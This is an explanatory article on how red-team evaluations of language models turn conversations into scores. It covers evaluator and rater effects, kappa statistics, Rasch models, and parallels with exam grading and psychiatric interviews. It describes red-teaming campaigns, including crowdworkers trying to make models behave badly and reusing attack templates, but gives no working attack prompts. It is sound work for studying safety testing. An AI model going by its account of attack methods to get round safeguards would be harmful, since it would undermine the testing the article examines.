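# Rater drift and evaluator effects in conversational red-team evaluations

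## How a conversation with a model becomes a score and then training data

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The practice later spread to computer security and then to developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a red-team evaluation, a person or another model talks to the model under test (the target model) and tries to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour. Developers often test a snapshot, a version of the model saved during training, and use what they find to decide how to train the next one.

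The outcome is usually reported as a number, such as an average rating or an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. That number depends on the target model, the evaluator (the person or model that conducts the conversation) and the rater (the person or model that scores it afterwards). Changing the evaluator or the rater may therefore change the number even when the target model stays the same. If the developer trains the next snapshot on the findings, the effects of the evaluator and the rater shape that snapshot too.

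### One session from start to finish

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early campaign at the AI developer Anthropic in unusual detail. The models it tested are long out of date, but the data are still in circulation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a comparison of four major red-teaming datasets.

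The team recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Between November 2021 and June 2022, they made 38,961 red-team attempts. At the start of each session, workers read instructions to "make the AI behave badly", a warning about upsetting content and a short list of example topics. They were to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before sending their first message, they wrote a short description of what they planned to try. The software then connected them to a randomly chosen model without identifying it.

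At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies for two reasons. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the worker had two chances per turn to catch a bad reply. Each choice also produced a labelled pair, with one reply marked as more harmful than the other. The instructions asked for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each paid task consisted of five conversations.

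The team used the labelled pairs to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two replies the workers had found less harmful. It gives any reply a harmlessness score, with lower numbers for more harmful text. It also learned from separate data on helpfulness, because a model can be harmless by refusing everything. Anthropic used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the system drafted sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the team adjusted the language model itself until its replies scored higher. A worker's choice between two replies could therefore slightly change how a later model answered everyone.

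Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let each worker judge what it meant. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, make the general point that people construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics rather than finding it ready-made in the data. This is almost literally true of the Anthropic campaign, where the preference model's standard of harm was a summary of the workers' clicks.

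Ganguli and colleagues also used the preference model to score every reply in a conversation, and kept the lowest score as a second measure alongside the worker's own rating. The two measures were only loosely correlated, and they supported different conclusions. The workers' ratings showed no clear link between a model's size and how hard it was to attack, while the preference model's scores showed RLHF models becoming harder to attack as they grew. Part of that difference may be circular, since RLHF had trained those models to do well on this kind of score. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected this by design.

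Other developers leave more of this process to staff. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes outside experts who write up each finding with the conversation, a category, a risk level on a fixed scale and their reasons for choosing that level. Staff then determine whether the finding breaks an existing policy, or whether the policy needs to change. Prompts that pass this stage can become seeds for automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts modelled on the red-teamers' own, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system handled them. In this process, the people who sort the findings decide what counts as harm at least as much as the red-teamers do.

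### Conducting and scoring are separate jobs

Ahmad and colleagues note that red-teamers contribute mainly by writing prompts and judging the output. In the Anthropic sessions one person did both at once, which makes it easy to miss that these are separate jobs that can go wrong in different ways.

The evaluator conducts the conversation, deciding what to talk about, how to phrase it, whether to continue after a refusal and when to give up. These decisions change what the target model writes. The rater judges how bad that writing is but cannot change it. Choosing between two replies involves both roles, because the evaluator scores the replies while still conducting the conversation. The final self-rating is only scoring, but evaluators are rating their own work after several minutes of trying to succeed, and they remember what they were aiming for, while an outside rater has only the transcript.

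To see how much this mattered, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale from 0 to 4, and agreement was low. When several people score the same transcript, any difference between their scores must come from the scoring. To isolate differences in how evaluators conduct conversations, several evaluators can talk to the same model while one rater scores all the results.

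An automatic scorer such as the preference model applies one standard to every transcript, which removes disagreement between raters. Scoring still depends on people, though, because that standard came from the workers who held the conversations.

### The score as a sum

A simple way to keep these influences apart is to write the score of one conversation as a sum:

> score = target model + evaluator + rater + (target model × evaluator) + time + noise

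Each term is a number of points above or below the overall average, and "×" marks a particular combination, not multiplication. The idea comes from educational testing. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, contrast the classical approach, which puts everything that disturbs a score into a single error term, with generalizability theory, which gives each source of error its own term. In one of their examples, a practical exam for medical students, the student talks to someone playing a patient while an examiner marks the performance. This closely resembles a red-team session, with the student as the target model, the patient as the evaluator, and the examiner as the rater.

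The target-model term is then the student's actual skill, which the exam is meant to measure. The evaluator term is the effect of the patient-player. Some players talk freely and others need coaxing, so students who get a quiet one have a harder exam. The rater term is the examiner's severity, meaning a lasting strictness or leniency, such as giving everybody half a mark less than colleagues would. The interaction term covers effects specific to a pair, such as when a student who is good with most people but does badly when shouted at gets the one player who shouts. The student's average skill and the player's average difficulty don't predict that result. The time term covers changes in the examiner's standard, which may have slipped by the last slot on a Friday, after thirty students. The noise term covers chance disruptions, such as a fire alarm.

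A single rating can reflect much more than the target model's safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average over a whole campaign is 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher means a more successful attack. The target model is safer than average, which contributes −0.5. The evaluator is skilled (+0.6) and uses an approach that happens to suit this model's weakness (+0.4), and a strict rater (+0.3) scores the result. The date contributes −0.1 and chance +0.3. The conversation gets a 3.0, which makes the model look much less safe than its rivals even though it is safer.

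A plain sum has a technical flaw, which is that it can run past the ends of the scale. Rasch models, a family of statistical models for ratings, avoid this by adding up the terms on the scale of log-odds. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to ratings of hateful comments on social media. With *p*ₖ as the probability that a rater chooses answer category *k*, their equation is

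> log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ how much it takes to say yes to this particular question, α the rater's severity and τₖ the height of the step from one category to the next. (In this setting a severe rater is one who is slow to call something hateful.) Sachdeva and Boudol warn that standard practice collapses these components into one score. Their equation has no evaluator term and needs none, because the comments existed before the study began. A red-team conversation does not exist until an evaluator holds it, and that is why the sum for red-teaming is longer.

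Ganguli and colleagues fitted a partial version of the sum to their own data. Their regression had a term for each worker, since some were much more effective than others, and terms for model size, type of safety training and the combinations of the two. It also controlled for the crowdwork platform and how harmful the worker's stated plan was. Their main results held, which is decent evidence that the differences they found between models were not merely differences between workers. But the regression had no term for a worker being unusually good against one type of model. It also could not separate the evaluator's effect from the rater's in the self-ratings, because the evaluator and rater were the same person.

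It had no term for time either, though an effect of time is hard to rule out in this campaign. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models needed the preference model, which needed data from conversations with an earlier model. Some of the conversations with that earlier model must therefore have come first, when the workers had less practice. The published data fields include an anonymous number for each worker but no date, so outsiders using only those fields cannot add a term for time.

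Once a study has enough overlap between models, evaluators and raters, statisticians can estimate each source's share of the variation in scores, called its variance component. In Tavakol and Brennan's exam, a large variance component for examiners would mean that they had marked inconsistently. This method has started to be used in AI testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses it to break down the variance of benchmark results.

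### Reliability, validity and kappa

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives consistent results, and valid to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures. It can be reliable without being valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a team could define undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". Every rater would agree on every transcript, but the count would have nothing to do with safety.

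Real failures of validity are less obvious. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as judges, lists several components of validity, two of which apply to the Anthropic campaign. Content validity means that a measure covers everything the concept includes. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although their models had been trained partly on code, so a low attack success rate would not have shown that the models were safe against such requests. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measurements of the same thing. Self-ratings were loosely related to harmlessness scores, which is a middling result.

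The kind of reliability depends on what is repeated. Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters give the same scores to the same material. Test-retest reliability, for conversations, is how far a second, separate conversation gives the same result as the first. In terms of the sum, checking inter-rater reliability varies the rater but holds the evaluator, the interaction and most of the noise fixed, because the transcript already includes their effects. A second conversation with a new evaluator on another day lets them all vary. So a team can find excellent agreement between raters without knowing whether new conversations would produce the same score.

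*A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* cites a finding by Vispoel and other psychologists that reliability figures from a single occasion can be inflated by as much as 24%, because they leave out passing influences such as fatigue.

It often helps to express reliability as the share of variance in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three experts rated the same AI responses, and that share was only about 27%. The rest was disagreement between raters and measurement error. Much of the disagreement was systematic and followed the experts' differing views of what an AI should do for someone in distress.

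The common statistic for yes-or-no judgements is kappa, which corrects the raters' agreement for the amount expected by chance. For example, two raters might each decide whether to flag each of 100 transcripts as harmful.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 transcripts, a raw agreement of 0.80. But each of them flags one transcript in five. If both did that blindly, they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the transcripts and both pass over 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes 0.68 by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

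> κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.375 is weak agreement despite the raw figure of 80%. In the table, at least one rater flagged 30 transcripts, but both raters flagged only 10 of those. Most of the raw agreement comes from harmless conversations that nobody would have flagged.

This is Cohen's kappa, the best-known version. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe others that define chance differently. If chance means that each rater tosses a fair coin, expected agreement is 0.50 and the same table gives a kappa of 0.60, so a report that gives "kappa" without naming the version omits important information. Cohen's kappa also depends on the base rate. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians agree on 85% of a set of fetal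 heart traces and have a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of AI judges, 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The kappas differ because chance agreement is 0.52 for the obstetricians and about 0.71 for the AI judges, as calculated from their raw agreement and kappa.

When almost every transcript gets the same label, kappa can be low or unstable even though the raters nearly always agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes this as a common problem in safety evaluation and therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues also recommend looking at agreement on positive and negative cases separately. In the table above, agreement is 0.50 for flagged transcripts and 0.875 for unflagged ones, which is probably more useful to a safety team than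 either the raw agreement of 0.80 or the kappa of 0.375.

High agreement does not guarantee that a scale works. The nine language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed well with one another on a question about violence, but they used its five answer options out of order, so a higher rating did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

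People red-team for two different purposes, to find failures and to measure how often they occur. Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks and stress-testing safeguards among OpenAI's goals. One transcript of a failure is enough for these goals, because it shows that the model can fail that way, whoever was typing. People want failure rates so that they can compare two models or show that a new snapshot is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teaming traditionally served the first purpose, and that people increasingly use its success rates for the second. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to do both in the same sessions.

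Differences between evaluators are useful when the goal is to find failures. A nurse, a tax lawyer and a teenager will try different things, and each may find a failure the others would miss. Ten evaluators who think alike would find little more than one would. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time pressure tended to pursue easy successes, while subject-matter experts had other priorities and explored them in more depth. A developer looking for failures would therefore want both groups.

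The same differences interfere with measurement. Suppose one evaluator succeeds against a model in 10% of conversations and another succeeds in 40%. If the first tests the March snapshot and the second tests the April one, the measured success rate would quadruple even if the snapshots were identical. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such mistakes to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one. More data does not help, because the two numbers are estimates of different things. The researchers ask anyone who reports a success rate to specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests the rate covers and under what conditions the attacks took place.

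Procedures that help workers find harmful replies can distort a rate in the same way. For example, showing workers two replies per turn raises the chance that they see a harmful one. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of two is harmful is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Over four turns the worker sees eight replies, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, assuming that the replies are independent and the worker's skill adds nothing. This inflation matters less within one campaign, since every worker used the same interface. Both 10% and 57% describe the model correctly, but the 57% is not comparable with another developer's figure from single replies.

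Pay also affects the results. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some reused one template repeatedly with small changes. Each successful reuse counts separately in a success rate, even though someone looking for failures would count them all as one discovery.

If an evaluation is meant to estimate how often members of the public will encounter harmful replies, its evaluators should vary as the public does, and the spread between them is part of what is being measured. Variety among evaluators is therefore not an error in itself. It causes problems when the mix of evaluators changes from one snapshot to the next, or when two or three unusually talented people stand in for millions of ordinary users.

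## How much the score depends on who reads the transcript

Two raters can read the same conversation and report opposite results. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rescore 1,000 transcripts on a scale from 0 to 4, and the reviewers often disagreed. Half of the transcripts came from the team's largest RLHF model, and half came from a model of the same size without RLHF that was given examples of good behaviour in its prompt.

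Each transcript then had four scores, one from the red-teamer who had held the conversation and three from outsiders. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer's score. The team calls this "poor to fair" agreement.

Part of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 comes from how Fleiss's kappa is calculated. It counts a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 0 against a 4, so a five-point scale gives raters many ways to disagree by small amounts. The yes-or-no figure matters more, because success rates depend on it. If about 35% of attempts succeed, as red-teamers reported for the whole campaign, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers would give opposite verdicts on roughly one transcript in five.

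The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 suggests that people score their own attempts differently than others do. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the red-teamer. If all six pairs average about 0.49 and the three reviewer-only pairs average 0.55, the three pairs with the red-teamer must average only about 0.43. Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreement, so red-teamers may have scored their own attempts either more generously or more harshly than reviewers did.

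Another possible explanation is that the reviewers agreed with each other because they had picked up common habits. They all came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and shared a chat channel where they could compare examples and ask the research staff questions. The red-teamers were mostly Mechanical Turk workers. To separate the two explanations, a team would need the same people to score both their own conversations and other people's.

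Ganguli and colleagues also point out that it takes an expert to tell whether an answer about weapons or chemistry is dangerous, and they did not know whether their raters had that expertise. Raters without it could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example by judging confident nonsense to be a serious failure.

Newer studies still have trouble defining success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that many took their criteria from an earlier dataset or classifier without stating them. When the researchers ran eight automatic scorers on the same outputs, the choice of scorer and cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The first author alone supplied the human labels, so there is no way to tell how much a second reader would have disagreed.

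### Raters from the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, chose raters for their backgrounds. In the study, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Each red-teamer tried to get the model to break an assigned rule. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, they also had an assigned group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Two raters then read the conversation and chose one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". For the hate speech and stereotype rules, the raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the team gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

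In-group raters judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 40% or 41% for out-group raters, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper's text reports a much larger gap for the two rules combined, 45% against 30%, but the 30% is probably a mistake, since the tables show 38% or 39%.

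A ten-point gap means that a developer who replaced outsiders with in-group raters between two snapshots would see hate-speech failures rise by a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because only 17% of the conversations had raters of both kinds, and the rest of it is between different people reading different conversations.

Whether red-teamers belonged to the group they were attacking made no clear difference. Those who did got the model to break some rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. For the rule they had been told to target, the rates were 26% and 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

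The raters also explained their answers in writing. Weidinger and colleagues found that the two groups tended to notice different things, so the in-group raters were not simply stricter. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge something offensive the user said, and they were more likely to cite a refusal or a disclaimer as a reason for clearing the model.

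In other data, outsiders sometimes see more harm than in-group raters do. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of toxicity ratings, found this for content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, but for content about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that in-group raters saw. Reclaimed language may be one reason for the higher ratings. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) notes that outsiders can mistake a slur that a group uses about itself for hate speech. Raters from the affected group are therefore not always the ones who will find the most harm.

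### When disagreement is error and when it is information

If two raters in STAR differed by two or more steps on the four-point scale, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The team kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators partly agreed with each side, and their notes show that raters disagreed for quite different reasons.

Raters often disagreed because of how the rule was worded. The policy told the model not to "promote" hatred, and raters could not agree on whether a story that depicts discrimination promotes it. One rater cleared a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice, reasoning that it encouraged people to stand up to discrimination. Raters also disagreed about who was to blame for a bad reply, and some held the user responsible if they had tricked or pushed the model into it. These disagreements reflect the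 rule more than the model, and a developer can settle both questions by rewriting the instructions.

Other disagreements are mistakes. STAR conversations averaged 16 turns, and a rater who skims the last five may miss the only bad reply. That rater will usually change the rating when shown the passage. A rater who recognises an insult that others have never heard will keep the rating, and will probably give the same one next month. Averaging across raters reduces the effect of skimming, because those mistakes are scattered, but it hides the insult. If one rater in ten recognises it and scores the transcript 4 while the rest give 0, the average is 0.4 and the transcript looks harmless.

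Demographic differences between raters explain little of their disagreement. *PluriHarms* (2026) tested how well raters' demographic and psychological traits, and combinations of them, predicted their ratings of harm. The best model used 24 predictors, 22 of them statistically significant, but explained only about 7% of the variance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics also predicted ratings only weakly in a conversational safety dataset with about 123 ratings per item. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.24 for that dataset. STAR's alpha was higher, at 0.50, but its raters had a written policy and in most cases a relevant background.

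A panel with the right mix of ages and ethnicities can still be a poor sample of opinion. Matching raters to the targeted group makes most sense when members have specific knowledge, such as what coded insults mean. Matching is less likely to settle whether a disclaimer excuses the paragraph that follows it.

### Severity, central tendency and halo

Individual raters also have habits that distort their scores whatever they are reading. Researchers in educational testing have studied these habits for decades, and Thomas Eckes's chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) discusses three of them.

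Severity is the most common evaluator effect. Suppose a model answers half of a harmful question and attaches a warning. One rater gives the attack a 3 and another gives it a 2, and they differ by about as much on everything else they read. They may rank the transcripts identically, but if a score of 3 or higher counts as success, they will report different success rates.

Central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater who never uses 0 or 4 gives a flat refusal a 1 and full compliance a 3. This halves the gap between the best and worst scores, so a safe model and a dangerous one look more alike.

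A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a reply affects their scores on separate questions. If a form asks about harmful content, accuracy and tone, a rude reply may get bad marks for all three even though its facts are right. The reverse is probably worse for safety, since a courteous reply with dangerous content may be scored too leniently.

*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) adds randomness, which is inconsistency without a pattern, and differential severity, which is strictness that depends on the topic. For example, a rater might be lenient about insults but mark any mention of drugs as a failure.

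Training does not reliably remove these habits. Eckes analysed a German writing exam in which eighteen trained and monitored specialists graded essays by 307 candidates. Raters 13 and 3 gave the same grade to only 5 of the 21 essays they shared, and Rater 3 was more generous on the other 16. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 12 of their 20 essays, one of the best results in the group, but they were also the two strictest raters. A candidate who drew that pair could receive two matching grades that were both too low. Checking agreement between two red-team raters has the same weakness, because it cannot reveal strictness or leniency that both share.

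### The many-facet Rasch model

Rasch models estimate severity and allow for it. In the many-facet version, a facet is any part of the situation that may affect the score, such as the transcript, the rater or the question on the form. The equation for hateful comments in the previous section works for transcripts too:

> log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

Here θ is the transcript's level on whatever the scale measures. As before, α is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the question and τₖ is the threshold for the step up to category *k*. A "severe" rater on the hate-speech scale was less likely to rate something as hateful. On a scale where high scores mean safe behaviour, like the one in the example below, a severe rater is strict with the model.

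The model's parameters are measured in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a transcript has θ = 1, the question has δ = 0 and the threshold between scores of 2 and 3 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (α = 0), the log-odds are 0.5, so when the choice is between 2 and 3 the rater picks 3 about 62% of the time. A strict rater with α = 1 has log-odds of −0.5 and picks 3 about 38% of the time. In Eckes's exam, the strictest and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart, so the same essay's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring grades were about 100 times greater with the most lenient rater than with the strictest.

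Differences in rater strictness can reverse a comparison between two models. In an invented example, a developer tests models A and B in 100 conversations each, and one of two raters marks each transcript safe or unsafe. Because of the work schedule, the strict rater gets most of A's transcripts and the lenient rater gets most of B's.

| | Strict rater: marked safe | Lenient rater: marked safe | Total marked safe |
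| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 32 of 80 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 100 |
| Model B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52 of 100 |

Both raters preferred Model A to Model B, and the strict rater passed A twice as often as B. B leads the raw totals, 52 to 48, only because the lenient rater read more of B's transcripts.

With one yes-or-no question, δ and τ drop out, and the log-odds of "safe" are the model's level minus the rater's severity. The strict rater's odds of marking A safe are 32 to 48, or 0.67, and the lenient rater's are 16 to 4, or 4, which is six times as high. For B, the strict rater's odds are 0.25 and the lenient rater's are 1.5, again a factor of six. The raters' severities therefore differ by ln 6 = 1.79 logits. Setting their average severity to zero puts the strict rater at +0.90 and the lenient one at −0.90.

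Adding the strict rater's severity back to that rater's log-odds gives A a level of −0.41 + 0.90 = 0.49 and B a level of −1.39 + 0.90 = −0.49. A rater whose severity was halfway between the two raters' would mark 62% of A's conversations safe and 38% of B's. After the adjustment, A leads by 24 points instead of trailing by four.

This method works only because both raters read transcripts from both models. If the strict rater had read only A and the lenient rater only B, the developer would have seen 40% against 60%, with no way to calculate whether the gap came from the models or the raters. The method also assumes that each model's transcripts were assigned to raters at random. Having both raters read some of the same transcripts removes the need for that assumption. This took little extra work in Eckes's exam. One additional rater graded two of the essays graded by each of the other seventeen,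 and those 34 essays linked all the raters.

Raw averages can be misleading about raters too. In the same exam, Rater 10's grades averaged 3.48 and Rater 15's averaged 3.58, which makes Rater 10 look slightly stricter. After the model adjusted for the quality of the essays each rater received, their averages were 3.94 and 3.32, so Rater 10 was a lenient grader who had received weak essays.

### Rasch models applied to AI data

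Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried the method on ratings that OpenAI had published from its research on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 model set-ups, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Where two people had rated the same summary, their agreement ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

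Their model lets each rater have different thresholds, so it can detect central tendency as well as severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler version that gives all raters the same thresholds. Most raters in their model had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were fairly strict. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the sources.

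The ranking changed after the adjustment. On raw averages, the T5 model came first, followed by another model trained on example summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. One of these two models had been scored by strict raters who favored the middle of the scale, including Rater 10, which helps explain its lower raw score.

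This is good evidence that the choice of raters can affect a leaderboard, but weaker evidence that the new order is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit a separate model for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a joint model with the source as a facet. Separate models do not automatically share a zero point, and without a shared zero point, differences between sources are hard to interpret. Many summaries also had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

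They also explain why AI developers may need such corrections more than exam boards do. Large testing companies use big pools of career raters, so a few unusual ones barely affect the results. AI projects often hire small groups for a short time, and in a group of fifteen, a single unusual rater like Rater 10 can noticeably affect the results.

Sachdeva and Boudol had much more human data. Their hate-speech scale comes from the project behind *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) and is based on 50,070 comments and 11,143 human raters. The original researchers had already used the model to check the questionnaire, and they reduced the answers to the question about genocide from five to two because raters did not use the five in a consistent order.

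Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments and questions at the scale positions estimated from human answers, then placed nine language models on the same scale as raters. All nine reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human. The models' severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted. Of 126 estimated adjustments, one for each combination of model and targeted group, 82 were statistically significant. For instance, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. A correction that subtracts the same amount from every score would miss this variation, which is called differential severity.

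### Whether a severity correction silences a minority

These models measure a rater's severity relative to other raters, usually setting the average rater to zero and correcting for any difference from that average. If nine out of ten raters are outsiders to the group under attack, the average mostly reflects the outsiders' standard. The tenth rater may be the only one who understands the insult, and the correction appears to treat that knowledge as bias.

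Suppose that ten raters score 100 transcripts for harm, and 20 of the transcripts contain a coded insult that only one rater recognises. That rater gives those 20 a score of 3 where everyone else gives 1, and agrees with the others on the remaining 80. The rater's scores are therefore 0.4 points higher on average than those of the other nine. A crude correction would subtract 0.4 from all of that rater's scores, including the 80 on which everyone agreed. The panel's average score for the transcripts with coded insults would fall from 1.2 to 1.16. Averaging, which teams do anyway, hides most of the rater's disagreement, and the correction hides slightly more.

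Analysts in the Rasch tradition keep the model fixed, whereas most statisticians adjust a model until it fits the data. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, Rasch analysts treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept. Here the model predicts that the tenth rater will score every transcript 0.4 points higher, but the real gap is 2 points on 20 transcripts and zero on the rest. Somebody should read those 20 transcripts because of this misfit.

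Software reports fit as a number that is close to 1.0 when ratings vary about as much as the model expects. Surprising ratings raise it. The Winsteps manual page *Rater misbehavior* explains that central tendency usually pushes it well below 1.0, because the rater becomes too predictable. An analyst cannot use this number alone to tell a careless rater from a perceptive one, since both produce surprising ratings. The analyst also has to check whether those ratings follow a pattern, such as clustering on transcripts about a particular group.

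Sachdeva and colleagues did this with the human raters of the hate-speech comments, letting each rater's severity depend on the group that a comment targeted. They called the differences "sensitivity" rather than "bias", because "bias" implies a correct answer, which nobody has. For Black raters, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were typically 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for equally hateful comments about white people. For white raters the figure was 0.97. Krippendorff's alpha, an ordinary agreement statistic, did not reveal this difference because it was about the same among Black raters, among white raters and in the whole pool.

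The reply is convincing when disagreement is selective, but it does not help when disagreement is uniform. A rater who believes on principle that all insults do more harm than the panel thinks will score everything about a point higher. The model will show high sensitivity and no misfit for this rater, and the correction will remove the rater's view entirely. An analyst cannot tell a principle from a quirk of scoring using ratings alone. Written reasons, like those in STAR, at least give the analyst some evidence.

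Even when a Rasch model finds a difference between groups of raters, someone has to decide whose standard to use. Sachdeva and colleagues argue that raters from the majority should adjust, because they lack the experience that the other raters have. STAR made a similar choice in advance by sending conversations to the people they were about. In a Rasch model, this means choosing which raters define the zero point. If one group is stricter than another by the same amount on every transcript, moving the zero point changes every tested model's failure rate but not their ranking. If the gap depends on whom the transcript is about, the ranking can also change, because two models may fail on transcripts about different groups.

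## How much the findings depend on who holds the conversation

Better scoring can improve the interpretation of a transcript, but it cannot show whether a different evaluator would have produced a similar one. Psychiatrists have studied this question for much longer than AI developers have. A psychiatric diagnosis rests largely on a conversation, so it depends on what the clinician asks as well as how the clinician interprets the answers.

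Researchers can check a diagnosis made by interview by having a second clinician either listen to a recording of the interview or interview the patient again without knowing the first diagnosis. Chmielewski and colleagues compared the two methods in *Method Matters* (2015) and found much higher agreement between clinicians with recordings than with second interviews.

The difference arises because a recording fixes the questions. If the first clinician never asks a depressed patient about manic episodes, a second clinician who watches the recording won't hear about any. Both will diagnose depression, and both may be wrong. A clinician who holds a new interview might ask about manic episodes and diagnose bipolar disorder.

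Suppose, as an invented example, that real differences between patients account for 50% of the variance in a set of scores. Another 30% comes from how each interview went, including who held it and what the patient happened to mention, and the last 20% comes from the scorer. Two people who score the same recording share the patient and the interview, so their scores correlate at 0.80. Two clinicians who are just as good at scoring but hold separate interviews share only the patient, so their scores correlate at 0.50.

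### A large trial of repeated interviews

The American Psychiatric Association used repeated interviews to test the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes the design. At 11 sites, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, and over 86% of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician four hours to two weeks later. The researchers wanted a gap long enough for the two diagnoses to be independent, but short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover between interviews. Clinicians talked to patients in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms.

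Kappa varied widely between diagnoses in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a precise estimate, nine fell below 0.40. Values from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" in the trial, but Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* that two leading researchers in the 1970s had accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory.

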